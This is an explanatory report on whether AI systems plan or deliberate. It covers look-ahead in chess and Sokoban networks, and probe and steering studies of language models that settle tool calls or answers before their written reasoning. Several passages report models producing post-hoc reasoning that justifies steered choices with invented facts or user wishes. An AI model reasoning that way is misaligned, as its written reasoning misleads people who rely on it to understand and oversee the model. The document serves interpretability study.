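Chess has long been the standard test of machine planning. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 30⁴ = 810,000 ways to play the next four moves, counting each player's turn as one move. Strong chess programs search selectively through such sequences and use stored knowledge to judge the positions they lead to.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to do without the search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, their program uses the network to predict the chance of winning with each legal move, and makes the move with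 the highest. This is the model-free robot's rule, except that the network can supply values for positions it has never encountered.

The network has to handle positions it wasn't trained on, because almost every game of chess soon reaches a new one. The researchers tested it on 10,000 puzzles. It found the whole solution to 95.4 per cent of them, though only 1.33 per cent started from a position in the training data. So it isn't a lookup table like Block's. But Stockfish had used search to produce the estimates the network was trained on, which would have taken a single computer about 8,864 days. Stockfish had therefore done much of the planning before the network played its first game.

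In fast games against people on Lichess, the program reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

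The network's lack of planning showed most clearly in positions it was winning easily. It sorts chances of winning into 128 bands, and several winning moves can fall into the top one. It might have a checkmate in three moves and another in five, start on one, and then switch to the other, because it doesn't carry a plan from one turn to the next. As a result, it sometimes failed to win. The researchers had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so a little of the program's play came from an engine that searches ahead.

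Search also makes other networks play much better. In the same researchers' tournament, adding search raised the rating of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, from 1777 to 2470. It raised the rating of Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, from 2292 to 2858.

A chess network with no search programmed into it can still make moves that look far-sighted. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind Leela, reports that one of the team's networks found a famous manoeuvre by the grandmaster Nigel Short, who walked his king up the board. The network may have recognised a pattern, or it may have looked ahead to some extent, since a network with many layers has room to develop a search during training.

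### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the part of Leela that proposes moves looks ahead. This network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers. It processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability. It keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine one square at a time.

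They began with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since these might need no look-ahead, and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. A player who never considers the rook move has no good reason to give up the knight. So if Leela looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this in three ways.

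- They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece added. Then they copied the activity for a single square from the altered run into the original one. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square of the third move reduced the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. Leaving aside the altered square and the squares of the first and third moves, even the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.
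- They found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, had an effect of at least 50 to 18 per cent in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- They trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's activity, to name the third move. It named the square where that move would end correctly 92 per cent of the time. A probe on an untrained copy of the network managed 15 per cent.

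The first two tests are more important because a network might contain information about a later move without using it. In these tests, interfering with that information changed the choice. But Jenner and colleagues selected positions in which look-ahead was likely, and they followed only one line of play in each. They didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, as it would if it were deliberating between moves.

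Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network further and found that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How much it did so varied greatly between positions.

A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), converted Leela's unfinished activity after each layer into a choice of move, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first, but the network finally chose a different one. The solution to 87.3 per cent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of them the network played a quiet move instead.

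The researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still working. They suspected that a general tendency towards safe play was overriding it in the last layers. To check, they used activation steering, adding a set of numbers (a vector) to the network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changed. When they steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised its score from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, although the network then failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

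Safe play is a sensible habit in ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose. In the forgotten puzzles, the network had worked out the right move but played by habit instead. So finding look-ahead inside a system doesn't show that the system acts on the result. Sandmann and colleagues don't yet know how the network implements its preference for safety, and they steered only one network. But their experiment makes it hard to classify Leela as choosing either by planning or by habit, because both contribute to a single choice.

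### A plan that nobody programmed

Leela learned from the results of searches, so perhaps it's not surprising that it picked up some look-ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that trained by trial and error, without a model of its environment or examples of planning. The network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes on to four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull the boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

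Networks of this design already behaved as if they planned. For example, they solved more puzzles when researchers made them wait before their first move. But clever rules of thumb might have explained this behavior. Bush and colleagues said a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for each of these inside the network.

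The researchers first trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network's activity contained predictions about its own later moves.

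Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The researchers saw several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a longer route replaced a direct one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the routes became steadily more accurate.

Finally, they tried to change the network's plan. They built levels with a short and a long way to the same result, where the network normally took the short one. Then they added vectors from the probes to its activity, marking the short way as one it would never use and the start of the long way as one it would. Adding them in the last of the network's three layers made the player take the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for vectors from untrained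 probes. In the first layer, the gap for boxes was smaller, at 56.2 per cent with trained probes and 31.5 per cent with untrained ones.

These interventions are good evidence that the routes guide what the network does. The evidence that the network evaluates the routes is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaced a bad one. The network's memory also has the same grid layout as the board, which suits a puzzle about moving between neighbouring squares. The researchers also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say nobody knows whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

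Even so, the result undermines Ashton and Franklin's assumption that a model-free system just looks up an action and never reflects. The Sokoban network is called "model-free" because engineers trained it without a built-in model, but it learned to make predictions of its own. Training without a model can therefore produce planning, so habit and planning needn't be mutually exclusive designs. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, likewise treats deliberation and planning as abilities that arise from reinforcement learning in complex systems. He finds it plausible that people have a reinforcement learning architecture too, but regards that as an open empirical question.

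This also makes Butlin's criterion harder to apply than it looks. The Sokoban network has no separate map that somebody could open and correct, but it predicts where its pushes would lead and changes its route accordingly. If acting for reasons depends on what a system's predictions do, there is a good case that the network acts for reasons. On the process reading of "thinking", the case that it thinks is also much stronger than the case for Berkeley's relay computer, because the network tries out routes, drops bad ones and acts on what remains. The comparison with the walker is still limited, since the network plans only how to move boxes on an eight-by-eight grid.

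## Does a language model reason before it chooses?

Unlike the Sokoban network, which plans without words, many language models write out their reasoning. A model that has a few tools and a request to play a song may write several paragraphs about what the user wants and what each tool does before it calls one or replies that it can't help. The model may have made its choice before writing these paragraphs, even though they look like the deliberation that led to it. People also write down reasons for things they have already decided to do.

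A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. By the time the model reaches the end of the user's request, it has done a great deal of computation without writing anything. Researchers can look for the choice in the activations at that point, before the chain of thought begins, and again at later points in the text.

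### How to date a choice

Researchers use linear probes to test whether a model's activations predict its choice, such as whether it will call a tool.

1. They run the model on a large number of requests and record whether it calls a tool each time.
2. For each request, they save the activations h of one layer at the last token before the reasoning.
3. They find a list of weights w that makes the weighted sum w · h high for requests that led to a tool call and low for the others.
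4. They test these weights on requests they did not use in step 3.

The usual measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random request that led to a tool call than to a random request that didn't. Suppose three requests that led to a call score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that didn't score 0.6 and 0.2. The probe ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. AUROC is more informative than accuracy when one outcome is rare. If a model makes no tool call on 87 requests out of 100, a probe that always predicts no call is 87 per cent accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

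A probe alone can't show that the activations affect the choice, so researchers also use activation steering, as they did with the chess and Sokoban networks. They average the activations for requests that led to a tool call, subtract the average for the rest, and call the difference v. While the model works on a new request, they replace its activations h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. If v changes more choices than other vectors of similar size do, it probably has something to do with the choice.

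A third method, *forced answer completion*, doesn't require access to the activations. Researchers cut off the model's reasoning after the first sentence and insert the marker that normally ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer. They repeat this after each later sentence and note when the answer stops changing. This shows what the model would answer if interrupted, which may not be a settled decision, just as a person can give a snap answer on request while still thinking.

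### Choices that come before the text

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied tool calls in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two reasoning models with about 4 and 9 billion parameters. They used test requests from When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In When2Call, the model has to choose between calling a tool, answering directly, asking for missing information and reporting that its tools can't help. The BFCL set mixes requests that an available tool can meet with requests that none can.

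A probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC fell early, about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, and was close to 1 again by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, either the first prediction was wrong or the model's choice changed during the reasoning.

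The researchers then steered each model on 100 new requests in each direction. At the strongest setting, the share of choices that flipped varied widely.

| Model and test set | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues report in their abstract that steering flipped 7 to 79 per cent of cases overall, although the weakest steering flipped only 2 or 3 per cent in some settings. A vector from an unrelated task, which separated true from false, flipped none, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in just any direction.

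When steering flipped a model's choice, the model's reasoning often justified the new one. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it mentioned the same problem, wrote that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100, and did so. Two other language models judged how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 When2Call cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, settings or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. But when steering away from a tool call flipped GLM-Z1-9B's choice on BFCL, the judges agreed on 39 cases, and in 24 of those the reasoning visibly wavered.

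These results show that v affects the choice, but they don't show that the model had chosen before it started writing. The researchers calculated v from activations before the reasoning, but they added it throughout, including at every token of the reasoning. Steering also had less effect on Qwen3-4B when it answered without reasoning. On When2Call, for example, the strongest push towards a tool call flipped 62 per cent of choices with reasoning and 29 per cent without it. This may be because v changed what the model wrote, which then helped change the choice.

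*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used probes to predict, before any reasoning, how five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters would answer yes-or-no questions. The predictions were almost perfect for questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, with scores of at least 0.988, but scored only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on the logic questions. The largest model, Gemma 2 9B, solved 65.4 per cent of them without reasoning and 89.6 per cent with it. It makes sense that an answer is harder to predict when the model needs reasoning to find it.

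Steering also changed models' answers here, and could make a model invent premises. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which supported the answer the researchers had steered it towards. Random vectors flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing between yes and no, but the probe's vector always flipped more.

### Answers that change on the way

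*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used forced answer completion to track a model's answer from sentence to sentence. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average. A probe trained to recognise when the answer had settled made it possible to cut about 500 tokens per query, with a loss of only 2 per cent in accuracy.

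The 32 per cent is an average over four very different tasks. The table below gives the share of queries in which the answer changed, for Qwen3-4B and for GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting. A change counts only if the new answer lasted for several sentences.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting one of several tools | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 2.7% |
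| Answering a multiple-choice question | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| Giving a number as the answer to a maths problem | 76.5% | 85.4% |

The figures for selecting a tool fit the early tool choices that Esakkiraja and colleagues found. In maths, however, the answer usually changed, so "decide early and explain later" is a poor description of how these models solve problems. In a similar test on school maths problems, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that small Qwen models were right 1.5 per cent of the time when they had to answer without reasoning, 14 per cent after two steps of reasoning, 27 per cent after three, and 56 per cent after the complete chain. It is therefore very unlikely that these models were explaining a correct answer they already had.

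Later reasoning may be useful even when it leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets the same total has checked it, and would have changed her answer if the second total had been different. To find out whether the extra 760 tokens are this kind of check, researchers would need to look at cases where the first answer was wrong.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports results for a system that reasons only when it is unsure. The system first assigns a probability to each option without writing anything. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, it chooses that option. Otherwise it reasons, and then combines its new estimate with the first one. In the cases where it reasoned, its accuracy rose from 57 to 93 per cent. It corrected 1,783 wrong first choices and introduced 94 new errors.

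Difficulty matters in larger models as well. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-120B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On easy questions that mostly required recall, their probes could read the final answer long before another model could identify it from the written reasoning. They call the reasoning after the probe can read the answer "performative", in contrast to the genuine reasoning they found on difficult science questions. Backtracking and apparent sudden insights almost always occurred in responses where the probe's reading also shifted sharply, so these moments were not merely performative.

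Most of the other models in these experiments are small, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't probe the strongest commercial models because the companies don't publish the parameters. A stronger model might settle more questions before it writes, since it can answer more of them without help, but people also give it harder ones.

### A choice that forms during the reasoning

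Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found that they could barely read a model's choice until its reasoning was almost over. They gave Qwen3-8B synthetic group conversations and had it decide at a particular moment whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice about 13 per cent of the time. They probed the model before, during and after its reasoning, and compared the probes with a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation.

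Before the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664. The text-only classifier scored 0.631, and the gap between the two scores was no larger than either one's uncertainty (0.034 and 0.053). The probe still scored only 0.64 to 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then 0.976 at the end.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the model may have written that it ought to stay silent, and the probe may be detecting that sentence. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without reasoning gives better evidence. With reasoning turned off, it spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 per cent for the same model with reasoning on. Reasoning also made it too cautious, and the share of good opportunities it missed rose from 2.6 to 57.9 per cent. Because the model usually chose differently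 when it reasoned, its reasoning can't have been merely a justification for the choice it would have made anyway.

The content of the model's reasoning mattered less than this suggests. When Mendi and Bent cut off the second half of the reasoning, 27.7 per cent of the choices changed, compared with 40.3 per cent when they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. The first half of the real reasoning therefore preserved more of the choices than filler did, by about 13 percentage points. They conclude that the content has a modest effect, and that much of the remaining change comes from disturbing the usual format.

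They also probed a *direct classifier*, which gives its choice without reasoning. At the end of the prompt, a probe could read its choice with an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.621 from the text alone. This is much higher than the 0.664 for the model that reasons, but the direct classifier seems to be a version of that model with extra training to make this choice, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The direct classifier also outputs its choice as the next token, so its activations must already contain the choice by the end of the prompt.

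The main result also has limits. Mendi and Bent ran the full set of probe tests on only one model, and most of the tests used short, reconstructed conversations. In complete conversations, they found a modest early signal that the text-only classifier didn't account for, though the choice was still much easier to read after the reasoning.

### What a probe may be reading

A probe can use information about the prompt to predict what a model will do, even if the model hasn't chosen yet. Similarly, a neighbour who sees that the left road is flooded can predict that a walker will turn right before she leaves home. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, so a program that only counted the tools could predict that the model won't call one. If the model's activations record that the list is empty, a probe can use this to make the same prediction.

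A text-only classifier shows how much the wording of the prompt gives away, which helps to rule out the possibility that a probe is only picking up that wording. Without one, Mendi and Bent's early result would have looked like weak evidence of an early choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such comparison, and Cox and colleagues' table of probe results doesn't include one. Their steering experiments partly make up for this, since steering along a feature that the model doesn't use shouldn't change what it does. But the model might represent early on that a tool matches the request and use this only later, when it chooses. Probes would then predict the choice and steering would change it, even though the choice came after the reasoning.

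Activations can contain information that such classifiers do not find in the text. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied which sentences of its reasoning a model needs. They used only maths problems that the model solved with reasoning but got wrong at least four times out of five without it. On these problems the model needed some of its reasoning but could do without most of it. Their best method of deleting sentences left, on average, between 18 and 31 per cent of the reasoning up to the answer, and the model could still produce the answer from what remained. Probes of the activations distinguished the necessary sentences from the removable ones with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Classifiers that used only the words did worse, and a strong language model that read the same text got no more than 60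 per cent right.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) identifies another source of error. A model names possible answers as it considers them, and just before each name its activations have to contain that name. A probe may therefore pick up the name the model is about to write instead of the answer it will finally give. To separate the two, Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the token just before it first named a wrong one. A probe trained to identify the next name was right 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent for guessing. A probe trained to identify the final answer from the same activations was right 22.1 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 18.6 per cent for guessing. When the model reached its conclusion, the final answer could not be read from its activations 16 tokens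 before the model wrote it, but could be read 85.7 per cent of the time one token before.

In another test, Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions, and its final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, the questions and the type of probe all differed from the earlier test, so Han and colleagues can't say which change reversed the result. The confusion they describe doesn't explain the early tool readings, because a reasoning model doesn't call a tool in its first word, but it does apply to the direct classifier's 0.997.

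### Working it out in silence

A model may have reasoned even if it chose before writing anything. The chess network in the previous section considered later moves in a single pass through its layers, without any words. A language model also passes the user's request through dozens of layers before it writes its first token, and a choice that is readable at that point may be the result of reasoning in those layers.

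*MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool that displays the words a model's activations are closest to producing at each token. In one example, Gemma-3-4B had to think step by step about a question whose answer was Canberra. At the question mark, "Canberra" was the top-ranked word from layer 25 of 34, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. The model may have worked out the country silently and then repeated the steps in writing, or it may have gone straight from the question to the answer by association. The early appearance of the answer doesn't show which happened.

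In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the intermediate step in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found that activity representing Texas contributed to its answer, Austin. When they replaced that activity with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model took two steps internally and that the second depended on the first.

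The same researchers found that Claude plans rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had more than one option ready, and its early selection shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. A probe that found "rabbit" at the start of the line would have detected a real plan, but the model would still have had to write the rest of the line to carry it out.

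The tool-call experiments don't show what kind of process preceded the early choice. The model may have compared the request with each tool, much as Berkeley's walker compares her destination with the signs, or it may have responded to a familiar phrase out of habit. A high AUROC is compatible with both. For evidence of silent deliberation, researchers would have to find the options inside the network and show that the choice changes when they alter what one option leads to, as they did with routes in the Sokoban network.

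A model can also work out only so much without writing, because each pass goes through a fixed number of layers. Writing gets round this limit by letting the model put down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there, as a person does with long division on paper. This probably explains why the Qwen models failed nearly all the school maths problems without written reasoning, while the choice of a tool hardly ever depended on it.

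### Reasoning that controls the action

Researchers can also test the influence of written reasoning by replacing it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto, 2026) did this with a driving model and found that it followed the written reasoning even when the images contradicted it. The model saw the road, wrote its reasoning and then gave a navigation command. When the researchers kept the images the same but substituted reasoning that didn't fit the scene, the model's F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missed commands, fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. When they kept the model's own reasoning but randomly reversed words for directions, the score was 16.80 per cent.

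This shows that the text can control the choice, but not that it usually improves the choice. Lin and colleagues trained another version to give its command first and explain it afterwards. It scored 74.50 per cent, slightly more than the version that reasoned first. A version trained without reasoning scored 73.49 per cent. But reasoning first raised a weaker model's score from 63.73 to 68.89 per cent, so it seems to help when the model can't yet interpret the road well on its own.

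The versions were trained differently, so they are hard to compare. The researchers also trained a single model on both orders, which allows a better comparison. It scored 71.71 per cent when it reasoned first and 74.04 per cent when it decided first. When it decided first, its explanation couldn't have influenced the command, because the model had already given it. Yet a reader who saw only the explanation might have taken it for the reasoning behind the choice.

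The effect of false reasoning also depended on the task. When the model had to draw a path to a target, mismatched reasoning increased its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Cox and colleagues found that a misleading argument could change more than half of a model's answers about anachronisms, even though it could answer the questions without reasoning. A model can therefore have an answer before it reasons and still change it in response to an argument for another.

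### How people compare

The best-known evidence that people choose before they are aware of it comes from an experiment that the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. Participants moved a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrical activity in the brain began to build about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Many readers concluded that the brain had decided about a third of a second before the person knew.

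In 2012, Aaron Schurger and two colleagues suggested another interpretation, in which brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a person with no reason to move at any particular moment moves when the activity happens to cross a threshold. Libet lined up his recordings by the moment of movement and averaged them. Since each movement followed a crossing, the average was bound to show a rise beforehand. On this account, the early rise makes movement more likely, but the decision comes only when the activity crosses the threshold.

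An early probe reading might also reflect a leaning that later reasoning can reverse. The tool experiments avoid the problem with how Libet selected his recordings, because their probes use both requests that led to a tool call and requests that didn't. Libet's participants also had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so in this report's terms they were picking. A model that has to work out whether a tool can do what the user wants has something to compare, and Libet's timings provide little evidence about choices of that kind.

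In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but in three of the fifteen trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even counting those who later said they had suspected something. In the rest, they often explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

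The steered models did something similar when they invented reasons for calling a tool. Johansson and Hall's participants had already chosen, and the card trick changed only what they believed they had chosen, but steering changed the choice itself while the model was still writing. The participants' false explanations also don't show that they chose without thinking, since they had compared two faces before pointing to one.

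## What do critics say is missing from a machine's choice?

Suppose a machine compares its options, works out where each one leads and acts on the result. Some critics would still say that it hasn't chosen, or that its choosing isn't thinking, because it lacks something people have. They disagree about what it lacks and whether a better machine could ever have it.

### Judgment

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. People treated it as a sympathetic companion, which disturbed him so much that he wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to a summary by the American Social Science Research Council, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his view, is computation that people can program a computer to do. Choosing comes from judgment, which can take emotions into account and compare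 apples with oranges without first reducing both to numbers.

Weizenbaum uses "deciding" and "choosing" in the opposite way from the first section. For him, deciding includes any comparison that a computer can calculate, while choosing requires human judgment. So when he says that computers can't choose, he isn't denying that they compare options.

Suppose a woman has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying near her father, who is ill. A program could score the job 9 out of 10 for money and 2 for time with her father, and score staying 5 and 9. If the two have equal weight, staying wins by 7 to 5.5. If money has a weight of 0.7 and time 0.3, the job wins by 6.9 to 6.2. The result depends on how much money matters compared with time with her father, which is what she has to decide.

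Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, finds a similar difficulty in adding apples and oranges. Anyone can add them by calling them all "pieces of fruit", though a teacher may say that nobody can. Somebody has to judge from the context whether that description is sensible before the calculation starts, because the rules of addition don't settle it.

Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because it gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world. John McCarthy, who ascribed beliefs to thermostats, misread this as a claim that computers will never be clever enough, in a hostile review called "An Unreasonable Book". In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered a draft of the review by quoting his own book, where he had said that he could see no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence.

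Whether computers *should* make such choices is a separate matter. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and even "psychiatric judgments" (he did not always use his own terms consistently), but says that they "ought not be given such tasks". He opposed computer psychotherapy even if it appeared to cure people, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, and this objection would apply even to a computer with excellent judgment.

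The two claims also differ in scope. Angus quotes Weizenbaum as saying that because we do not now have a way to make computers wise, we should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. This leaves open whether a future computer might be wise. But if judgment requires having lived a human life from childhood, no computer will ever have it.

Reviews of the book were mixed, and Sarasin (2022) finds that slightly more than half of those in English-language journals were favourable. The critical reviews contain the best replies. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) summarised the argument in three steps.

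1. It is wrong to make people less than "whole persons" in how we treat them.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they have to ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs that call for understanding and empathy.

Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed out that it is sometimes right to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. So even if step 2 is true, step 3 doesn't follow until someone explains which kinds of treatment are dehumanising. He also said that, taken to extremes, the argument implies that the worst human decision-maker is better qualified than the best program. He thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. However, a language model's written reasoning doesn't always show how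 it chose.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg objected to step 2. In a review he sent to the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) called Weizenbaum's arguments "mainly repetitious assertions of his personal faith". But he found one of them persuasive, that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of having been human and "having shared love". He thought machines were unlikely ever to have this experience, and that it would be undesirable if they did.

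McCarthy (1976) didn't accept even that much. *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* points out that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's, even though their experience is very different. Turing had already used Helen Keller's example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to argue that a machine without legs or eyes could still be educated, as long as teacher and pupil could communicate.

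Keller's example shows that understanding people takes less shared experience than one might expect. But she had a body that got hungry and tired, and people who loved her. A language model learns from an enormous number of descriptions of human life without living one. Nobody has shown whether those descriptions are enough for it to understand people.

Even if Weizenbaum is right, his objection covers only some choices. A judge without children can still rule sensibly on a custody case, and choosing the road to Kalamazoo takes no experience of love. Angus, a sympathetic reader, noticed that Weizenbaum explains what is wrong with calculation but says little about what judgment does instead. This makes it hard to tell whether a given machine has judgment.

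### Origination

A much older objection holds that a machine's choices belong to whoever programmed it. In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing noticed that Lovelace's sentence doesn't contain the word "only", though people often repeat it as the claim that a machine can *only* do what we order. She was also writing about one machine, the Analytical Engine. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that the engine could think for itself, but added that it might have had this ability without her or Babbage realising. With enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any other digital computer, so if any digital computer can originate something, the engine could have done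 so too.

The version with "only" would apply to every machine, and Turing offered two answers. One was that machines often surprised him. A programmer can write a short list of rules without knowing what they will produce. Turing thought that people who deny such surprises assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for numbers they had not tried.

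This shows that the person giving the orders may not know the result. But an unpredictable result isn't necessarily original, since a coin toss is unpredictable too and nobody calls it original.

Turing's better answer was that machines can learn. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea of what was happening inside it, so he said it was strange to claim that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The Sokoban network is a good example, since nobody told it to build its routes from both ends at once.

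W. Mays, a philosopher who replied to Turing in the journal *Philosophy*, thought that what a machine does can always be traced back to a person. In *Can Machines Think?*, he describes someone asking a human calculator how she does a sum, translating her answer into code and putting the code into the machine. Another machine could do this work, but a person must have programmed that machine, or the one before it. Mays compared the result to a player piano, which copies a pianist's performance.

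The comparison to a player piano suits a program that somebody wrote line by line, because somebody also put every note on the piano roll. It suits a trained network less well, because the people who chose the reward and the training method didn't know what policy would result. People's ideas also have outside sources. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work hadn't simply grown from a seed that a teacher planted. If an outside source ruled out originality, nobody would be original. Whether it would also rule out free will is a further question.

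Turing suggested thinking of originality as a matter of degree. Give most minds an idea, he wrote, and on average they produce less than one idea in reply. If each idea leads to *k* more on average, and *k* is below 1, the total including the first is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

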